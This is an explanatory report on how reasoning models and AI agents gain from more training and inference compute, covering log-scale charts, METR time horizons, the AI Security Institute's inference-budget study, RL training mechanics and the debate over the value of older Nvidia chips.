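# Reasoning models and agents: what the evidence shows about their returns to compute and the value of existing chips

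## Reasoning models, agents and the meaning of returns to compute

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and it produces them one at a time. For a given model, each token takes roughly the same amount of calculation, so a longer answer uses more computing power, or compute. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result until it has finished the task or used up its budget.

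Reasoning models and agents both perform better when they get more compute, either while the developer trains the model or while the model works. The return to compute is the gain in performance from multiplying compute by a given factor, usually ten. These returns matter to investors as well as engineers. Early in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $600 billion, much of it for data centers and the chips inside them. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that an H100, a chip from 2022, was worth more than it had been three years earlier because the models that run on it had become so much better. Older chips are ordinarily expected to lose value quickly, since chip designers release better ones every year or two.

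### Three places to spend compute

A language model uses compute in three stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The second is reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL training best, because a computer can check the answers. The third stage is inference, which means running the finished model. Inference compute is the compute the model uses each time it works on a task.

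The boundary between training and inference is a little blurred. RL training consists largely of inference, since the model must write out its attempts before it can receive any reward, and a developer can also run one model at great length to produce training examples for the next. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) therefore separates inference during training from inference at deployment. The developer pays for inference during training once and can spread the cost over every later use, while inference at deployment adds a new cost each time the model is used.

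Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, answers 100 billion questions, and uses one cent of inference compute on each. Training adds another cent per answer, so each answer costs two cents. If the developer spends ten times as much on training, an answer costs 11 cents, but a tenfold rise in use brings that back to two. If instead the model writes thirty times as many tokens per answer, an answer costs 31 cents, and more use can't bring that below 30.

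Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL training added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In the case he examined, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, this training let the model make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and the longer chains accounted for most of the improvement.

An advantage of inference spending is that users can vary it by task. They can spend a thousand times as much on a hard mathematical problem as on an easy question, whereas scaling up pre-training raises the cost of everything the model does. Ord also notes that if each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Longer work on each task therefore increases demand for chips, including old ones, for as long as customers will pay for it.

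### What a straight line means on a logarithmic axis

Charts of returns to compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor: 1, 10, 100 and so on. The vertical axis shows a test score on an ordinary scale. OpenAI launched o1 with two such charts, one for RL training and one for inference, and on both the points lie close to a straight line. Such a line has the formula

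score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. On an ordinary chart a straight line would show steady progress for steady spending. Here it shows that each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. Ord made this the theme of Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which warns that many readers had taken the o1 charts for something more impressive than they were.

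Ord found that scores on many reasoning-heavy tests rise from about 20% to about 80% when inference compute increases 100-fold, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. By this rule of thumb, if $1 of compute per task yields a score of 20%, $10 yields 50% and $100 yields 80%. The first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the second costs an extra $90. A third would cost an extra $900 at the same rate, but the pattern can't continue that far because scores can't exceed 100%.

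So the line has to bend, usually into an S-curve that is flat at the bottom, nearly straight in the middle and flat again near the top. In one standard version, the logistic curve, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same number. In this example that number is four, so the odds go from 1:4 at $1 to 1:1 at $10 and 4:1 at $100.

| Compute per task | Score on the straight line | Score on the S-curve |
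|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | −10% (impossible) | 6% |
| $1 | 20% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 80% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 110% (impossible) | 94% |
| $10,000 | 140% (impossible) | 98% |

The step from $1,000 to $10,000 adds about four points, compared with 30 for the step from $10 to $100. It may still be worth paying for if a buyer needs reliability, because it cuts failures from one in 17 to one in 65. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, observes in a 2026 note on measures of capability that the last five points of reliability, above 95%, may be worth much more than five points gained at 40%.

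Real curves may also flatten well short of 100%, reaching a plateau where more compute brings almost no further gain. A plateau near 100% may mean only that the test has no harder questions left, while one at 40% reflects a limit of the model or of how people are using it. A better model can improve on the old curve by reaching each score at lower cost, by climbing more steeply, or by flattening at a higher level. Forethought treats the last two as more substantial progress, because a constant saving does little against costs that grow exponentially. Telling these improvements apart requires scores for both models at the same levels of spending, which companies often do not publish.

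Pre-training also has diminishing returns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the error takes a million times as much compute. If that relation holds evenly along the way, a tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11%. Each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pre-training compute of its predecessor, which would cut the error by only about a fifth. Yet each could clearly do much more than the model before it. Arguments about AI progress therefore depend a good deal on whether they measure returns by the reduction in error or by what the models can do.

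### Time horizon

Percentage scores are hard to interpret for agents, whose tasks range from a minute's work to many hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using human completion time as the scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

To estimate an agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and fits a logistic curve for the agent's probability of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's *Task-Completion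 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are shorter at higher success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that the 80% horizon is only about a quarter of the 50% one.

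The measure describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A long run may even be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, and describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two had any outside effect, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A large volume of work does not make a task long either. In METR's terms, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

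A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a manager can safely hand over every two-hour job. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's inventors, gave several reasons in a note for METR (2026). Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons also vary greatly by subject, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project.

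Plotting time horizon against compute has two further problems. First, the same proportional gain in horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Second, a published horizon normally comes from a single, generous token budget (the most tokens a model may use on one attempt), so it doesn't show by itself how much worse the agent would do with a smaller budget or how much better with a larger one.

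Task suites also become outdated. By May 2026 METR was labeling measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The chips

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Google and Amazon design their own, but the dispute over the value of existing chips is mostly about Nvidia's. Nvidia announced the A100 (Ampere generation) in 2020, the H100 (Hopper) in 2022, the H200 (also Hopper) in late 2023 and the B200 (Blackwell) in March 2024. Large deliveries generally began some months after each announcement.

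The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, while the B200 is a new design from the Blackwell generation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, and SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at 2,250 trillion. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. In March 2026, Patel expected it to start shipping that year and to reach very high volumes in 2027.

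### The argument under test

Patel argues that because manufacturers cannot make enough chips, the price of an H100 depends on what a customer can earn with it, and that better models raise that amount. He grants that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chip, the H100's price would fall with each generation, because customers could get the same work done more cheaply on the newer chips. His argument needs five premises.

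1. More inference compute keeps raising performance. OpenAI advanced this with its o1 charts. Ord doubts how far it goes, since current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of additional compute can exceed.

2. Further training keeps raising what a model can do with its inference compute. OpenAI and other developers were optimistic about this in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, an account of work by the research group Epoch AI. Ord argued in November of that year that the cheap gains from RL training were almost over.

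3. Agents turn this performance into work worth more than it costs. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, argue this from SemiAnalysis's own use of agents, in which a few dollars' worth of tokens replaced many hours of staff time. A reason for doubt comes from Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, who tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the organization's standard for an employee.

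4. Software progress lets the same chip do more. Nishball and colleagues report that software changes alone raised the output of one Blackwell chip 14-fold. The doubt here is about older chips, and it comes from their own measurements: with both systems well tuned, the newest Blackwell system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as an H100, at a total cost per chip only about 70% higher.

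5. Owners of existing chips capture part of that value. Patel advances this, citing AI companies that have signed new multi-year rentals of H100s at prices well above what the chips cost to run and pay off. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from a technology policy center at Princeton, takes the opposite side and argues that each new generation lowers what anyone will pay for the old one; the investor Michael Burry, by Patel's account, gives the chips three years or less.

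The fifth premise can fail even if the other four hold, because a chip's owner has to share the gains with the model's developer and users. Nishball and colleagues, who side with Patel, reported in May 2026 that rents for H100s were rising but the AI labs were taking most of the new value.

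## How performance rises when a model spends more compute on a task

OpenAI's inference chart for o1 had a single axis for compute, but a user can spend extra compute on a task in two ways. Serial scaling extends one attempt by having the model reason for longer, take more actions or revise its answer. Parallel scaling runs several separate attempts and picks one result. Neither changes the model, so any gain comes only from the extra compute.

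In a single long attempt, the model can build on what it has already found, but it has to detect and correct any misunderstanding it starts from. Separate attempts start afresh, but none can use what another has found, and a person or a program has to choose among the results. Search methods combine the two approaches by scoring unfinished attempts, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. However, a search can drop every path that leads to the right answer, and further compute will not then recover it (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

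### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that failing once doesn't change the odds next time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

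If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, so the model can solve the task almost every time, provided someone can recognize a correct attempt.

The formula also helps explain why scores often rise in a nearly straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks on which the model's chance of success per attempt is 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve most of another group, so its score rises from about 4% with one attempt per task to 25% with ten, 58% with 100 and 88% with 1,000.

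The calculation doesn't hold when attempts share the same error. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so two models that both score 5% can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task, 100 independent attempts per task will solve nearly all of them. If it always solves the same five tasks in 100 and repeats the same mistake on each of the others, 100 attempts will still solve only those five.

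Repeated attempts help real models on some questions but not others. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 80 times on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions. At high reasoning effort, it answered correctly 45% of the time on average. If it had had a 45% chance on every question, 80 attempts would have solved all of them. Instead, it solved 82% of the questions at least once, including 341 that it solved every time, and never solved the other 650.

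An older experiment shows that the gain from extra attempts can depend on a problem's difficulty. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, up to 256 attempts at finding the shortest route through a set of points, and counted the best attempt. Its score rose from 42% to 95% on small sets but did not improve significantly on large ones.

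A correct answer among many is also of little use to someone who can't identify it. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems. The strongest configuration, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was right 75.6% of the time with a single answer, and at least one of its 80 answers was right on 91.7% of the problems. But choosing its most common answer scored only 78.3%, so using 80 times the compute raised the score by less than three points. Choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average scored 65.8%, worse than a single answer. With more answers to choose from, this method is more likely to pick a wrong one with an unusually high rating.

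Using a model as the judge recovers part of the difference. On another 186 problems, Hariri and colleagues had a Qwen model grade each answer without seeing the official solution. On 8% to 16% of the problems, depending on which model had written the answers, the pool contained a correct answer but the judge still failed to pick one.

Voting stops helping fairly soon, because the count settles on the model's most common answer and further attempts only confirm it. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will usually pick the wrong one, and a vote over 1,000 almost always will. According to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, voting raised the score of Minerva, an early mathematics model from Google, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain flattened before 100 attempts.

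### The AI Security Institute's study

Most published scores come from one compute budget and one set of rules, which makes it hard to compare returns across tasks. In June 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). They gave six models the same tools and instructions on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

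TerminalBench contains tasks done at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro contains tasks that require changes to real software. FrontierMath contains research-level math problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations that a grader marks against doctors' criteria. The study also used earlier AISI runs of two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. The first test was a set of 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden code. Ten models took it, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Five models took it, with up to 100 million tokens. These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

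Each model attempted every task in the five main benchmarks five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. When its working history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. A separate check stopped attempts in which the model gave three or more answers in a row with the same meaning.

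To draw a curve from these runs, the researchers recorded two numbers for each attempt i: the best score it ever reached, sᵢ, and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, κᵢ. The attempt's own curve is then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the model's curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. Suppose that four of five attempts succeed, after 1, 2, 6 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve stands at 40% at 2 million tokens, 60% at 6 million and 80% from 9 million onward.

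The researchers measured whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget, or cap, with

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, converts it into points per tenfold increase. A rise from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling, for example, gives a slope of about five points. McFadyen and colleagues treated a slope below one point as a plateau. That threshold is low, since on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each, two extra successes during the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as "still rising".

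These curves also use the best answer from each attempt, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so they can only rise or stay flat and cannot show any harm from longer work. When the researchers instead scored the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

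### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the budget that other evaluators typically allow, or at the upper end of the range where those budgets vary. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
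|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increase was small. For each tenfold increase in budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, though extrapolating from such a small range is risky. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely rose even with more than 600 times the usual budget.

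For the two largest gains, the spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models benefited far more than others. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, and its average gain amounts to about one and a half of them. Even the largest gains are well below Ord's rule of thumb of 30 points for each tenfold increase, partly because the models already solved many of the tasks at the starting budgets.

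AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, seems to conflict with these numbers. It reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million.

Much of the difference between the June study and the July summary comes from their starting points. The usual budgets run from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The June study measured from the top of each range, and the July summary measured from near the bottom, where the curves are steeper.

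AISI did not say whether the 25% was relative or in percentage points, but the June data strongly suggest it was relative. Average FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points, from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at the 10-million-token cap. That is a relative gain of 23%, close to the 22% in the July summary. A gain of 22 points would contradict the June results, in which scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only about 12 points even when measured from 64,000 tokens. If the 25% figure for software is also relative, scores on those benchmarks rose from roughly 53% to 66%. That gain of about 13 points for a tenfold increase in tokens is similar to the gain on FrontierMath.

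### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their runs to compare one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score was 42% with one full-budget attempt and 61% with ten short ones. On TerminalBench, it rose from 66% to 72%. The gain was only about three points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

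Some tasks take many tokens before an attempt can succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one long attempt once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the total had to reach at least 23 million, because an agent with too few tokens runs out before it has read the code and tested a change. Parallel attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

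Scores on HealthBench appeared to rise the most, from 50% to 78%, but that gain is less reliable because a model graded the answers. Compared with two stronger models, the grader was substantially too generous on 17% of answers and too harsh on 18%. Counting only the best of ten attempts favors those the grader overrated, so these errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, although the researchers argue that they do.

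A user can also decide when to abandon an attempt and start again. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, bases this decision on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the token budget grew, because very short attempts hardly ever worked. It then rose because the extra tokens went increasingly to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake. Starting again makes more sense from about the point where the cost begins to rise.

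### What newer models do with the same budget

A newer model might beat an older one by solving harder tasks, succeeding more often on the same tasks or using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it writes to do so. The comparison covers every benchmark except The Last Ones, which is a single task.

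Reach improved on all six benchmarks. The researchers estimate that, for tasks of average difficulty, it rose between the oldest and newest models by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the capture-the-flag puzzles, but by less than four on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, with gains ranging from 10 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 61 on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath estimates rest on 12 public problems, which may have been in the newer models' training data.

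Efficiency gains were less consistent. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag puzzles, half as many on HealthBench and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. The researchers found no significant saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens and could hide a saving, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the four benchmarks where they had appeared before, and there was still none on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had too few such tasks to repeat the analysis.

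AISI concluded in July that newer models gain more from additional compute. The June figures support that for some kinds of work. Once models had begun to solve any tasks, later ones gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in compute on the capture-the-flag puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the gain had little or no relation to a model's release date.

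### How far away the plateau is

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that performance often plateaus only at amounts of compute that no one can afford to test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argued that single scores hide trends that matter for both safety and capability. Brown proposed that evaluators plot performance against compute and that developers' safety rules account for what a model can do with a large but realistic budget.

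AISI's cybersecurity work shows how quickly testing costs could grow. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost around $3,600 for one model. If costs rose in proportion to the limit, the same test with a limit 100 times higher would cost about $360,000. Time is also a constraint, because one long attempt can't simply be divided among more chips. According to the Stanford slides, o1 worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes, while the systems of 2026 could run for days or weeks.

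Several of the curves support Brown. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag puzzles at 50 million. The low bar for "still improving" weakens this evidence somewhat. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have had no sign that any model could complete it.

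Older models often stopped improving early as they spent more compute. AISI observed that until late 2025, giving cybersecurity agents a larger budget mostly raised costs without producing more successes, because the agents lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. In its tests of models from November 2025, however, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, and the gains had not tailed off when the tests ended.

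On other tasks the plateau is easy to find. All six models reached it on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six reached it before 5 million tokens, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models flattened before the newer ones did. A model's curve can flatten even when the model has not used its whole budget. On HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. With different instructions or tools, the models might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

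*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks for plateaus in published results by plotting, for each half-year of model releases, the average score of the ten best models at each level of token use. The curves flattened in every period. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score.

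The points on each curve belong to different models, and a model may use many tokens because it is inefficient, so the curves are weaker evidence about any one model than they may seem. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison avoids this problem by testing two gpt-oss models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Both usually improved with more tokens, but by very different amounts. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service agents.

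Most of Ruiloba Portilla's results come from exam-style questions, whereas most of the curves still rising in AISI's tests come from agents working in a computer environment. Brown's claim holds up much better for agents than for a model that answers questions from its own knowledge.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can also lower a model's score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One task began with a trivial statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant probability puzzles or computer code, and then asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always two.

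Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model choose, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. In both versions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 70% in its shortest natural answers to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and it did better when asked to reason more if the distraction was code. The researchers report that the models that failed often considered the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant material.

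In another task, models predicted a student's grade from facts about the student's life. When they reasoned longer, several models relied less on sensible guesses and more on features that looked relevant but weren't. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning didn't hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic tests.

Experiments that control the length of a model's reasoning give better evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. When a model chooses its own length, an answer may be long because the model was already struggling, and cutting it short would not have helped. For example, when OpenAI's o3-mini chose its own length on logic puzzles, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones, yet it improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Balachandran and colleagues also noted in 2025 that unusually long answers can be a sign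 that a model is struggling. They found that DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mathematics competition, for nearly the same accuracy.

Work from 2026 extends these findings but mostly shares this weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers per question by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. With clean prompts, longer answers were better on two benchmarks and worse on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, they were worse on every benchmark and for every model. Agents that search the web or read long files meet such material constantly, so the result matters even if length is partly a symptom rather than a cause.

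*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that when researchers push a model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped, its accuracy rises at first, then falls as the model begins to repeat itself. Sometimes the model reaches the correct answer early and then abandons it. Very long reasoning may also never reach an answer. In tests by Hariri and colleagues, 16% of gpt-oss's high-effort responses to mathematics problems hit the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none of its low-effort responses did.

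These results limit how people should use long reasoning, but they do not refute the gains that AISI measured. The strongest results come from tasks that researchers designed to mislead models, and from models that were at least one generation old by late 2026.

### Why checkable tasks gain most

AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try something else. Each round gives it information it could not get by reasoning alone, and it can keep the version that passes its tests. A model that revises its advice to a patient has no such test, so it has only its own judgment to decide whether the new draft is better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which covers a wide range of methods, similarly concludes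 that extra compute works best when it produces varied attempts and something reliable can judge them.

AISI's feedback experiment comes close to isolating the effect of checking answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, and the two conditions differed only in whether the model was told if its answer was right. Repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points over the first submission with this feedback and by nine points without it. Even the nine-point gain counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. On TerminalBench, feedback did not significantly change whether a model eventually succeeded, probably because the agent could already run commands and see the results. The smaller gain on the exam is the better guide to ordinary use, because people who ask a model a question usually don't know the answer and so can't tell it whether it is right.

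Repeated attempts help less when the check on the answers sometimes accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and a test passes every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the test will pass 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones. Only about a third of the answers that pass are correct, and more attempts won't raise that share. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much stricter, accepting about one wrong answer in 2,000. Those errors could inflate the score by at most half a point over ten attempts, but by nearly five points over 100.

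A reliable test solves the problem of choosing among a model's attempts, but it can't supply an idea the model lacks, so it helps much less when the model keeps making the same mistake. Software is among the easiest kinds of work to check, yet performance on SWE-Bench Pro hardly improved beyond 16 million tokens, and most of the unsuccessful attempts ended in repetition.

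## How performance rises with more RL training

Extra attempts help only on tasks that a model can already solve sometimes. RL training makes the model solve such tasks more often, ideally on the first attempt. Anyone can test a finished model with a larger token budget, but outsiders have trouble measuring the gains from RL training because few can afford to repeat it.

### How the training works

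*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which a model learns from mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The training program picks 48 problems.
2. The current model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem, or 768 in all. An attempt may contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, after which the program cuts it off and makes the model answer.
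3. A checker compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. For each problem, the program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward. The result is that attempt's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

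Suppose the model solves a problem in four of its 16 attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +0.94, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one does. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RL method, is based on comparing each attempt with its group's average.

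If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail more than 98% of the time. Developers therefore need moderately difficult problems and a model that is already fairly good at them. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they excluded problems whose attempts all earned the same reward from the calculation, and when they permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

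Agents learn the same way, except that their attempts also include actions such as running a program. In both cases, much of the compute goes into writing the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. When estimating training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed during RL training, compared with 15% to 35% during pre-training.

### How little information an attempt yields

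In pre-training, the model gets a correction after every token, because the training text shows what the next token really was. Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each token carries about three bits of new information for most of pre-training. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward yields at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the exact amount is

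information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Ord assumes that the first reasoning models wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, RL training yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the pre-training figure. For an agent's task that takes a million tokens, it yields at most a three-millionth of the pre-training figure.

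These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A developer can give partial credit for partial success, which conveys more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since much internet text is worth little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task.

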